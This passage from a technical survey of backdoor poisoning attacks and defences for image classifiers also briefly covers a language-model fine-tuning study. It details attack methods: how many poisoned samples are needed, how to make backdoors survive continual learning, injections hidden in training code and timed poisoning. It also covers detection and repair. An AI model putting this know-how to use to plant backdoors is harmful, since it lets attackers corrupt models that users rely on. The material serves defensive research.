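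*SilentCall* (2026) reports something similar for an existing language model that is trained further. Its 161 runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, defined as 90% attack success, and 750 were not always enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data did affect concealment, since the backdoor was no longer hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

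These results make it plausible that a fixed number of poisoned images could also backdoor classifiers of very different sizes. They don't establish that number, which depends heavily on the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack with a faint pattern that the attacker can compute without any data, had a success rate of 74% on CIFAR-10 with a single poisoned image and a change of up to 10 in pixel values. With 20 poisoned images and a change of up to 4, the rate was 37%, but it rose to 96% when the attacker used a change of up to 10 in the test images. How much the poison contributes to these rates depends on how often the same pattern fools a clean network, which Liao and colleagues checked for their adaptive mask.

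Theory doesn't give one rule for all cases either. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) covers cases where one poisoned sample is enough. It also reviews earlier proofs, some of which require a constant but possibly very large number of poisoned samples, and others a number that can grow with the dataset. In the simplified model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), poisoning a larger share of the training data strengthens the response to a faint trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one.

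For an attacker who has to get images into someone else's dataset, the number of images may be the harder limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and checked the sources of the first 100 results. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes would hold 0.01% of the whole, or about 130 images in ImageNet.

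## How long does a backdoor last when the model goes on learning?

A backdoor lasts as long as the model does if nobody trains the model again, because the weights don't change. A model that keeps learning from new data can lose its backdoor even if the owner never suspects one. How soon this happens depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor, how the owner trains the model, and whether the new data contains more poison.

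### Why clean training weakens a backdoor

Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting because each training step lowers the loss on the current batch, and nothing in the basic formula preserves what the network learned from earlier batches. A learned rule survives if new data keeps reinforcing it, or if later updates happen not to change the weights it depends on. New photographs of stop signs reinforce what the network already knows about stop signs, but clean data never reinforces the backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger.

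In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) attribute the removal of backdoors by fine-tuning mainly to catastrophic forgetting, and use continual learning techniques to counter it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report that simple backdoors in language models also fade after updates.

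In the earlier example of 500 patched images, clean training would not have removed the backdoor. The network added w·d(x) to its score for "bird", and d(x) was 0 on clean images, so training on them would not have changed w. In a real network, the weights that detect the patch probably also help to detect edges and shapes in ordinary images, so clean training changes them. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

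Suppose w starts at 14 and each clean update removes 10% of it. The probability of "bird" for a patched truck then changes as follows:

| Clean updates | w | Probability of "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 10.2 | 96% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 80% |
| 7 | 6.7 | 45% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 12% |

The backdoor seems to work almost as well as before after three updates, but has mostly stopped working after seven. If w had started at 10, the initial probability would still have been 96%, but it would have fallen below 50% after four updates. Two backdoors with similar success rates right after the attack can therefore last very different lengths of time.

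### Counting clean updates

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured this decay for an attacker who can poison data but knows nothing about the model or its training. They trained a small ResNet on half of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set, then updated all its weights 15 times on new data. For each update, they rotated the MNIST digits by another 4 degrees or slightly shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Without updates, this drift would have lowered accuracy from 99% to 46% on MNIST and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR-10, so the model's owner had good reason to keep training.

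The attacker poisoned 10% of either the initial training set or the data for the first update, and all later data was clean. The team tried three triggers: a *BadNets* patch, a blended pattern, and WaNet, which warps the image slightly. They defined a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates after the poisoning stopped for which the attack success rate stayed above 50%.

All three backdoors faded on both datasets, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the forgetting probably came from learning the new images. Weight decay can't have been the main cause, because at the settings used for the updates it would have shrunk a weight by only about 5% in 1,000 steps.

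Backdoors planted in the initial training set usually lasted longer than those planted in the first update. Li and colleagues suggest that training from scratch spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. A simpler possible reason is that the initial training ran for 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, while each update ran for only 5. At the same injection rate, the network was trained on the poisoned images 8 to 16 times as often during initial training. The result is useful to an attacker choosing which stage to poison, but it doesn't establish that starting from random weights makes a backdoor more durable.

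Several other things affected how long the backdoors lasted:

- **Visibility of the trigger.** Larger patches, stronger blending and stronger warping all made the backdoor last longer. WaNet, the hardest trigger to see, had the shortest life.
- **Change in the data.** The more the new images differed from the old ones, the faster the backdoor faded.
- **Step length.** When the team raised the step length from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor survived a single update. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 60%, although a schedule that raises the step length from 0 to 0.5 and then lowers it back to 0 avoids most of that loss.
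- **Injection rate.** Adding more poison helped at first, but beyond a certain rate the backdoor's life grew shorter and eventually fell to zero.

The effect of the injection rate contradicts the team's own theory. Let α be the share of poison, and suppose the attacker's model minimises

α × poison loss + (1 − α) × clean loss

If both losses are strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards like a bowl with a single lowest point, the distance between the poisoned model and the clean optimum is at most

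α G / (α σₚ + (1 − α) σ_c)

where G is the size of the poison loss's gradient at the clean optimum, and σₚ and σ_c measure how strongly the two losses curve. If G is 10 and both curvatures are 1, the limit is 0.1 for 1% poison and 1 for 10% poison. The number of clean steps needed to return to within a given distance of the optimum grows in proportion, so ten times as much poison should take about ten times as long to remove.

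If the loss is bowl-shaped, clean training always leads back to the same point, so the model is almost certain to forget the backdoor. But a deep network's loss has many low points, and at some of them the network may classify clean images well and still have the backdoor. The theory also assumes that the clean data comes from the original distribution, whereas the experiments changed the distribution at every update. The theory helps explain why backdoors fade, but it can't predict how many updates a real one will survive.

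### Older attacks on continual learners

Continual learning methods are designed to reduce forgetting, so they might also preserve backdoors. Guo and colleagues tested three existing attacks on one such method, Learning without Forgetting, which trains the model on new tasks while keeping its outputs for old tasks close to what they were. The attacks were *BadNets*, Narcissus (a clean-label attack), and a dynamic attack whose trigger varies from image to image. A ResNet-18 learned SplitCIFAR10, which divides CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and the attacker planted the backdoor in the first task.

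Guo and colleagues used heat maps to see which parts of a patched dog photograph the model relied on. After the first task, the model relied on the trigger and labelled the dog "cat". As it learned more tasks, it came to rely on the dog's face and the correct label returned. They report that all three attacks failed after two or three new tasks. With generative replay, which mixes imitations of old images into the new data, the correct label returned at the second task for Narcissus, the third for *BadNets* and the fourth for the dynamic attack.

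These failures concern a single example image. With Learning without Forgetting, attack success rates over all five tasks averaged 75% for *BadNets*, 74% for the dynamic attack and 73% for Narcissus. If *BadNets* started near 100%, it must still have averaged about 69% over the other four tasks. The team's conclusion that existing attacks are ineffective in continual learning is therefore too strong, although they report a significant decline in later tasks.

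On the other hand, 75% may overstate how much of the backdoor remained. Each task has only two classes, so if the success rate includes images that already belong to the target class, a model without a backdoor would score about 50%. The paper doesn't say whether it excludes them. It also doesn't explain how a dog labelled as a cat fits the first task, which it describes in another experiment as airplanes and cars.

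### Which weights stay the same

Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of a network where a backdoor might last. They trained a small fully connected network on SplitMNIST, five tasks of two digits each, and measured how far the weights moved between tasks. The weights moved by an average of 3.93 with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and 9.52 with A-GEM, which stores old samples and uses them to constrain later training. Methods that penalise change generally moved the weights less than methods that replay old data.

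Which layers changed most depended on the method. With elastic weight consolidation, the last of the three hidden layers changed most, as one would expect if early layers detect general features. With the other five methods, the earlier layers changed more. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the early layers, as Yao and colleagues did, therefore can't rely on those layers to stay the same unless the victim freezes them.

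The clearest differences were between individual neurons. The team trained a ResNet-18 on SplitCIFAR10 with A-GEM and picked out the 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task. Over the next four tasks, the weights of those neurons changed by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. An appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what seems to be the same comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the important neurons changed less in both sets of figures.

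The likely reason is that different tasks relied on mostly different neurons. The largest overlap between the important neurons of any two tasks was 6.4%. Later training was therefore less likely to change the neurons that the first task needed, so a backdoor stored there was more likely to survive.

### Two attacks designed to last

Guo and colleagues built two attacks on these findings. In the first, the blind task backdoor, the attacker hides malicious code in a software library that the victim uses for training. The code adds triggers to some of the victim's images during training and changes the loss to

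L(f(x), y) + λ L(f(T(x)), t)

The attacker never sees the data. When the model learns a new task, the code also penalizes any rise of more than 5% in this combined loss on each earlier task. For example, if the loss on the first task was 0.20, the penalty applies during later training once that loss exceeds 0.21.

In the blind attack, the malicious code is still running during later training. The combined loss therefore still includes the backdoor, and training maintains it along with the model's ordinary knowledge, so the attack doesn't show that a backdoor can survive clean training.

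The second attack, the latent task backdoor, is a better test of survival. The attacker controls the training of one task, and all later tasks use clean data and honest code. The attack has three steps:

1. Measure how important each neuron is for the task, using the same kind of measure as elastic weight consolidation.
2. Take the top 2% of neurons and select 70% of them if the victim's method penalises change, or 90% if it replays old data.
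3. Add a small value to the weights of the selected neurons, and train the model on images with the trigger.

The loss in the third step is

L(f(T(x)), t) + max(0, L(f(x), y) − ε)

with ε set to a tenth of the backdoor loss. If the backdoor loss is 0.5, for example, a clean loss of 0.04 adds nothing, while a clean loss of 0.20 adds 0.15. Training can therefore concentrate on the backdoor as long as the model stays accurate enough on clean images. Unlike the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues, this one doesn't depend on the victim freezing any layers.

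The team tested both attacks with six continual learning methods, two networks and three datasets, poisoning 5% of the first task's images. The latent attack's success rate averaged about 90%, with a low of 82% for a ResNet-18 on SplitCIFAR10 using XdG, a method that activates a different set of neurons for each task. The blind attack's lowest rate was 85%, on MNIST digits with shuffled pixels. On the ResNet-18, the latent attack reduced clean accuracy by an average of 3.9% for methods that penalise change and 5.2% for replay methods. An owner with a clean model for comparison might notice this drop.

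The results on ordinary MNIST digits are doubtful because the trigger was a 4-by-4 square of pixels set to 0 in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues had found that this corner is normally black, so the trigger would change nothing unless the software used a different brightness scale. The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem.

A control experiment supports the idea behind the latent attack. The loss on triggered images stayed low through all five tasks when the team put the backdoor in important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task onwards when they put it in randomly chosen ones.

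The latent attack also worked with less regular triggers. Randomising the patch's colours and positions lowered the success rate by two to five percentage points. When the trigger was an orange ball in a real photograph, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with Learning without Forgetting and 82% with generative replay.

The attack also worked when it started later in the sequence. With elastic weight consolidation and ten tasks of shuffled digits, the team planted the backdoor in the first, third, fifth, seventh or ninth task. Success rates stayed between 81% and 97% and fell by less than 1.4 percentage points per task on average.

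Both attackers need to do more than add samples. One has to change the victim's training code, and the other has to train the model on a whole task and edit its weights, which amounts to checkpoint tampering. An attacker who can only supply data to a stream cannot choose which neurons store the backdoor. In the same test with Learning without Forgetting, the two attacks averaged 92% and 90%, about 15 points more than *BadNets*.

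### What poisoned data can do alone

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker with much less control, who sees only the current task's data, can add poisoned samples equal to at most 5% of it, and knows nothing about the model. They attacked 11 continual learning methods, mainly on permuted MNIST, a sequence of ten tasks that each apply a different pixel shuffle to all the digits. The trigger was a 6-by-6 checkerboard in the top left corner, and the attacker labeled every poisoned image as the first class of its task.

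The team measured accuracy on triggered images after the model had learned all ten tasks. When they poisoned only the first task, the backdoor survived the nine clean tasks that followed for most of the methods, and it also worked on images from those later tasks. With generative replay, accuracy on triggered images from every later task fell to nearly zero.

Very little poison was enough to backdoor models trained with some methods. When 0.1% of the first task's data (about 60 images) was poisoned, a model trained with elastic weight consolidation classified only 14.5% of triggered images correctly, averaged over all ten tasks. A model that gave every digit the same label would score about 10%. If the test had equal numbers of all ten digits, the trigger must have made the model misclassify roughly 95% of the images outside the target class.

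Zhong and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success, so their results are not attack success rates in the usual sense. They also measured the models only at the end, so their results show that the backdoors survived nine tasks but not how much they weakened after each one.

Generative replay can keep producing images with the trigger after the attacker has stopped. The generator, a network that learns to imitate images from earlier tasks, also learns from the poisoned ones and may reproduce their trigger. In a test with ordinary digits, the attacker poisoned only the first task, which contained zeros and ones. The generator later added the trigger to imitations of twos and threes from the clean second task.

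XdG resisted backdoors best when the model was given the task each test image belonged to. Because it uses largely separate neurons for each task, a backdoor planted in one task had little effect on the others.

Different datasets probably explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and Guo and colleagues' finding that *BadNets* fades. When Zhong and colleagues repeated their tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor had a weaker effect on other tasks. They suspect that models trained with the methods they tested forget so much on these harder datasets that they forget the backdoor too. Permuted MNIST may also favour the attacker, because if the team added the checkerboard after shuffling the pixels, it was the only pattern that looked the same in every task.

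If this explanation is right, better continual learning methods would also preserve backdoors better. The attack by Nguyen and colleagues on prompt-based learning gives some evidence for this. It succeeded almost every time, even though the attacker supplied data only in the first of five stages. The pretrained transformer stays frozen in this kind of learning, so later tasks can't change the features that the trigger relies on. The attacker had also prepared the trigger for a model that keeps changing. So an attacker doesn't always need control over code or training to make a backdoor last, at least when most of the network stays frozen.

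### Renewing and timing the poison

An attacker who can keep supplying data doesn't need a long-lasting backdoor. Liao and colleagues propose a timed injection, in which the attacker adds poison only around the time the backdoor is needed and can adjust the amount along the way. Their main experiments don't measure how quickly the backdoor fades afterwards.

Li and colleagues confirmed that a backdoor stays intact if the attacker poisons a large enough share of every update. They also found that poisoning two or five updates generally made the backdoor last longer after the poisoning stopped, but not for every trigger and dataset.

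The patched-truck example suggests why repeating the poisoning early may add little. The effect of a poisoned image on w is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of "bird". At the start, p is 0.1%, so each poisoned image has almost its full effect. After three clean updates, p is still 96%, and a new poisoned image has only 4% of the full effect. After five updates, p is 80% and the effect is 20%. An attacker with few samples would therefore do better to wait until the backdoor has partly faded.

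Spreading the poison over several tasks can also reduce the number of samples needed. Zhong and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in the second, fifth and eighth of ten tasks, which did similar or greater damage than poisoning 5% of a single task and took about 1,800 poisoned samples instead of 3,000. The attack also worked when each poisoned task contained only two of the checkerboard's six rows and the full pattern appeared only at test time, which makes the trigger harder to spot in the training data.

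A longer stream also gives the attacker more opportunities. If an attacker has a 30% chance of poisoning any one task, and the chances are independent, the probability of poisoning at least one task in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Poisoning the model shortly before the backdoor is needed leaves less time for the model to forget it, but the backdoor may then work less well on images from older tasks. When Zhong and colleagues poisoned only the last task of a model trained with generative replay, accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks fell by about 30%. They think the drop was small because the model had already learned to classify the older images by their ordinary features, and the training method preserved that knowledge. Umer and Polikar had more success with late poisoning of replay methods, partly because their poison included images from the first task.

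None of these studies measures how quickly a backdoor fades after batch-by-batch online poisoning, or compares that rate with those of the other routes under the same conditions. Guo and colleagues report figures for each task, but their attacker controls training. Li and colleagues' study is the closest, but its attacker poisons the data for a whole update, and the model trains on that data for five epochs. In Liao and colleagues' road-sign experiments, the network trained on each poisoned sample only once, so those backdoors might have faded sooner.

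## Which defences can be used in each setting?

The choice of defence depends mainly on what the defender can inspect. A developer who collects a fixed dataset can examine every image before the final training run. A developer who updates a model on a stream of images can examine only those that have arrived so far. Someone who downloads a pretrained model may have only its weights and a few trusted images.

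### Filtering a whole dataset

People can't check millions of images one by one, and a program can't easily detect poisoned images from raw pixels because ordinary photographs differ so much from each other. Filters therefore usually train a network on the suspect data first and compare the features it computes for each image. If the network has learned to associate a patch with the label "bird", the patch strongly affects its features, so patched trucks labelled "bird" should form a small group apart from the real birds.

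Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, collect the features φ(x) of all images with that label, and subtract their average φ̄.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((φ(x) − φ̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
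6. Train a new network from random weights on the remaining images.

The third step works because poison increases the variation in one particular direction. If poisoned images make up a share ε of a class, and Δ is the difference between their average features and those of the clean images, they add

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance in the direction of Δ. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, the poisoned group lies 8 units away, and ε is 10%. The variance towards the poisoned group is then about 6.8, so v points that way. A typical clean image scores less than 2 and a typical poisoned image more than 50.

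Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. With 10% poison, the groups have to be about 8σ apart, and with 1%, about 24σ. They did not try to find the smallest constant, so closer groups may be separable too. But a small amount of poison is harder to find unless its features are very unusual.

Tests of the filter used CIFAR-10 and triggers as small as a single pixel. With 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, eight attacks had success rates between 90% and 99.9% before filtering. The filter left at most seven poisoned images in each case. After retraining, the networks gave triggered images the target label about as often as a network trained on clean data. In the hardest case, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

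The defender doesn't know which class contains the poison, so the filter removes images from all of them. If the defender expects at most 500 poisoned images, the filter removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 are clean. This hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a developer with a small fine-tuning set can spare fewer images.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, a different team from the one behind the sunglasses attack, split each class into two groups instead. They take the outputs of the last hidden layer, reduce them to ten numbers per image, and use k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of two centres. The algorithm always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the team tried three ways to decide whether one of them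 is poison:

- **Size.** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while digit classes with 15% poison split 85/15.
- **Fit.** A score for how well two groups describe the data was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. Real birds should mostly come out as "bird", and patched trucks as "truck".

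Reclassification was the most reliable method, although it requires another training run. With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of images in the right group, and it made no errors on American road signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned. The clustering needs no trusted data. However, poisoning at 10% or less failed to plant a backdoor in the road-sign network, so these tests don't cover the low rates that many later attacks use. If a class contains 75 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, k-means may well split the clean images by some natural difference instead of separating out the poisoned ones.

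Finding the poisoned images can also reduce the training needed to repair a model. The team gave the poisoned digits their true labels and continued training on those images alone, which took 14 epochs, compared with 80 epochs on the full dataset when retraining from scratch.

### Poison that doesn't stand out

Both filters assume that poisoned and clean images have different features. Saha and colleagues tested the spectral filter on their hidden-trigger attack, in which the poisoned images have correct labels and no visible patch. They ran the filter only on the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and set it to remove 135 images, or 15% of the class. For most pairs of classes, it removed none of the poisoned images. Removing 15% at random would have caught about 15 of them, so the poisoned images were apparently closer to the class average than many clean ones in the direction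 the filter measured. The filter did better on only one pair, where it found almost half.

A subtle trigger can cause the same problem even when the poisoned images are mislabelled. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activation clustering does not separate the groups well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel. The spectral filter removed most of the poisoned images in a similar attack, so the outcome depends on the filter as well as the trigger.

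The same survey describes a filter against feature collision that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in feature space. If an image labelled "dog" has features like those of a fish, most of its neighbours will be fish, and the defender can discard the image. An attacker might get round this by adding enough similar poisoned images that they become each other's nearest neighbours.

### One detector for three kinds of training

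Most filters were first tested on networks trained from scratch. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared seven of them in 56 attack settings, including fine-tuning and self-supervised training, in which a network learns features from unlabelled images. Even for models trained from scratch, the results varied widely with the attack and the share of poisoned images. All seven filters failed against a clean-label attack with a faint, optimised trigger, and they generally did worse when the poisoned share was very low or high, such as 0.05% or 20%.

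Feature-based filters were much less effective for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because the poisoned images stood out less. Training from scratch can amplify the trigger's effect on the features, but frozen features can't adapt to the trigger. A filter that works well when a model is trained from scratch may therefore miss the same poison in a fine-tuning set.

Pan and colleagues' own method, also called ASSET, trains a separate network to behave differently on clean and poisoned images. The defender needs about 1,000 trusted images, which don't have to be labelled. The training alternates between two steps:

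1. Adjust the weights to lower a loss on a batch of trusted images.
2. Adjust the weights to raise a loss on a batch from the suspect dataset.

For clean images, the two steps roughly cancel out because similar images appear in both batches. Poisoned images appear only in the second batch, so their loss rises. The method then flags images with unusually high losses.

For unlabelled data, the loss is the variance of the network's scores for the k classes:

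(1/k) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

where zᵢ is the score for class i and z̄ is the average score. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 give a loss of 0, while scores of 6, 0 and 0 give a loss of 8. Clean images should end up with nearly equal scores and poisoned images with very unequal ones.

This simple version works poorly when poison is rare, because clean images dominate each suspect batch. It also fails if the network trains for so long that it memorises which images came from which set. Before the second step, the full method therefore uses a small network to classify the images in each batch as trusted or suspect, based on features from a model trained on the poisoned data. The second step then raises the loss only on the images that this small network most confidently classifies as suspect.

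To decide how many images to remove, the defender sets aside the half with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest, and removes every image whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve. The defender doesn't need to guess the injection rate, but must assume that the attacker poisoned no more than half the dataset.

Pan and colleagues report that ASSET's average detection rate exceeded the best existing method's by 69.3% in self-supervised training and by 33.2% in fine-tuning. These are presumably percentage points. Every existing method averaged below 26% in self-supervised training, so with a relative gain of 69.3%, ASSET would have missed more than half of the poison.

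The number of poisoned images a filter misses matters more than its detection rate. A filter that finds 90% of 500 poisoned images misses 50, not far below the roughly 75 that were enough for the *BadNets* attack to work in Turner and colleagues' experiments. If the attacker poisons 5,000 images, the same filter misses 500.

In theory, poison should also be detectable if poisoned images never occur naturally, because the clean and poisoned distributions then don't overlap and an error-free detector must exist. This argument doesn't show how to find the detector or how long it would take to run. It also doesn't apply when a dishonest annotator uses ordinary sunglasses as the trigger, because clean photographs contain sunglasses too.

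### Several attacks at once

A dataset collected from the internet could contain poison from several attackers. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 and six in the German road signs, each with its own trigger and target label, poisoning about 8% and 10% of the images respectively. The networks learned all the backdoors at once with little loss of clean accuracy. In the road-sign data, a single-pixel trigger failed completely on its own but succeeded more than 90% of the time when the other attacks were present.

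None of the six existing defences tested was adequate. The spectral filter did best on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded against it almost every time. A filter that looks for unusual frequencies in the images removed so much of CIFAR-10 that the retrained network did no better than chance.

BaDLoss records each image's loss after every epoch and compares these losses with those of 250 trusted images. Suppose a clean image's loss goes from 2.0 to 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. A network may learn an image with a patch trigger much faster, with losses of 2.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. It may learn an image with a subtle trigger much more slowly, with losses of 2.3, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.2. Both sequences are far from the clean one. Earlier defences usually looked for only one of these patterns. For example, Anti-Backdoor Learning treats images with an unusually low early loss as poison, so it would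 miss poisoned images that the network learns slowly.

With BaDLoss, the average attack success rate was 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the road signs, compared with averages of 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defences. One attack on each dataset still worked. BaDLoss also discards 40% of the training set, or 20,000 images on CIFAR-10, of which at least 16,000 are clean. The accuracy loss was small, but discarding 40% would probably leave too few images for developers who fine-tune on a few hundred.

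### Filtering a stream

A developer who updates a model after every batch can't collect all the data before filtering it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* analyses filters that accept or reject each example separately as it arrives. Two of them use the average μ₊ or μ₋ of each class, which the defender computes in advance from trusted data:

centroid filter: accept x if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ

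slab filter: accept x if |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

Here y is the label that came with x, and τ is a threshold. The centroid filter rejects any x too far from the average for its label. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two labels' averages.

The two-feature network from earlier sections shows the difference if it gains a third feature that responds to the trigger. Source images average (2, 0, 0) and target-class images (0, 2, 0). Every image in the table arrives with the target label:

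| Arriving image | Features | Centroid score | Slab score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target-class image | (0.3, 1.8, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Source image with a patch and a false label | (2, 0, 5) | 5.7 | 8 |
| Target-class image with a patch | (0, 2, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Target-class image with a faint trigger | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 4, both filters reject the falsely labelled image. Only the centroid filter rejects the target-class image with a patch, and neither rejects the one with a faint trigger.

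The study concludes that the slab filter may be highly effective overall. It also finds that filters work well when the classes are far apart and the data has few dimensions, but less well on harder problems. These results come from linear classifiers and attacks meant to lower accuracy. The slab filter may not do as well against backdoors because, as in the example above, a trigger can affect a feature unrelated to the difference between the classes.

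A filter that checks one example at a time can't detect that 50 images with the same label share a faint pattern, because it never compares them. The spectral filter needs a group of images to find the direction in which they vary most.

### Waiting, rolling back and testing

A developer can avoid this problem by delaying updates for a week and filtering that week's images together before training on them. However, the model then adapts to new conditions a week later.

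The developer still needs a suitable filter. If the developer in Liao and colleagues' road-sign experiment had collected all 250 batches first, poison would have made up about two thirds of an average-sized target class. A filter that treats the smaller group as poison would then have removed the clean images. The reclassification test would still have been usable, because it doesn't depend on the size of the groups.

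A developer who keeps old checkpoints can undo an attack by restoring one from before the poisoning and repeating the later updates without the bad images. This requires keeping the data as well as the weights, and knowing roughly when the poisoning began. The developer can also run the old and new models on the same images from everyday use and check whether the new one assigns some class much more often.

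Testing a model before release is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the test measures only accuracy. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that the choice of trigger greatly changed the attack success rate but hardly affected accuracy. A better test would also search the new model for a trigger. Releasing updates less often also keeps the attacker from trying out the trigger after each batch and stopping once it works, but an attacker who knows the schedule can still add poison shortly before a release. These arguments are based on how the attacks work, and the study of stream filters doesn't test them.

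### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished classifier can't filter its training data, but can search for a pattern that makes it assign one label to everything. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method by Bolun Wang and others, does this for each label t in turn. It looks for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ Σ |m|

over a set of clean images x. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pixel the pattern replaces. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model assign label t to every image, and the second keeps the mask small. Changing a clean model's answer for every image usually takes a large mask, but if the model has a backdoor for label t, a small patch is enough.

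The method then looks for unusually small masks. It scores each label by dividing the distance between its mask's size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median distance. It flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its score exceeds 2. Suppose the masks for ten labels have sizes 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median size is 69 and the median distance from it is 6.5, so the first label scores (69 − 15) / (1.4826 × 6.5), or about 5.6, and the method flags it.

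This test fails when many labels have backdoors because, as Alex and colleagues point out, the median mask size is then small too. If seven of the ten masks have sizes from 12 to 20 and the other three are around 70, the median is about 17, and even the smallest mask no longer looks unusual.

Trigger reconstruction also assumes that a small mask can reproduce the trigger, which is not true of a faint pattern over the whole image. Abbasi and colleagues note that it works against reusable patches but works poorly against triggers that differ from image to image and backdoors inherited from a pretrained encoder. It is also slow, because it repeats the search for every label. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a model with 250 classes at more than eight days.

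### Pruning and fine-tuning on trusted images

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images until accuracy on a trusted test set has fallen by a chosen amount, then fine-tunes the network. It makes sense for networks like the stop-sign classifier of Gu and colleagues, where some neurons became active only when the sticker was present. It is less likely to work against the attack by Guo and colleagues, which puts the backdoor in neurons that the main task needs.

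The simplest repair is to fine-tune the whole model on trusted data. Truong and colleagues tested this on three networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained each network on a poisoned dataset, then on a smaller clean one. To poison the data, they replaced 10% of the target class with triggered images from other classes. For their flower dataset, the clean set contained only about 640 training images.

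| Data, network and trigger | Attack success before clean fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50, black square | 75% | 8% |
| Flowers, NasNet, black square | 65% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, faint stripes | 90% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet, black square | 74% | 9% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. Some of the remaining attack successes are probably ordinary errors, because a network with 88% accuracy on five kinds of flower would give a particular wrong label about 3% of the time. The 18% for NasNet is too high to be explained by ordinary error alone. Fine-tuning also failed in some cases where the trigger covered the whole image and was easily visible.

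Changing the original training can also help. In one study, adding a loss term that affects how closely images of the same class group together in feature space lowered the attack's average success rate from 82% to 51%, with little loss of accuracy. This was not a sufficient defence alone.

The attackers in all these experiments controlled only data. An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint can also prepare it for the victim's clean fine-tuning, as in *Poison-then-Hide*. In that paper, further training also brought the backdoor back after several attempted repairs.

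### Looking only at the last layer

Yu and colleagues describe a much faster detector, DFBScanner, which reads only the weights of a classifier's last layer and needs no images. The last layer computes the score for the target label as

z_t = w_t · φ(x) + b_t

Training on a poisoned image adds some of its features to w_t and raises b_t. After many such steps, the target label's weights may look different from those of the other labels.

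In some of the team's networks, the target label had unusually large weights, while a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger had an unusually large b_t instead. DFBScanner therefore combines several measurements, compares them with the pattern expected of a clean model, and flags the most unusual label as the likely target.

The tests covered more than 5,000 backdoored models, with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. The method detected 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. The best earlier method that needs no data detected less than 65%.

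False alarms would still be a problem for a large model repository. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, the detector would find about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 950 clean ones, so only about one in eleven flagged models would have a backdoor. The detector could serve as a first check before a slower method such as Neural Cleanse.

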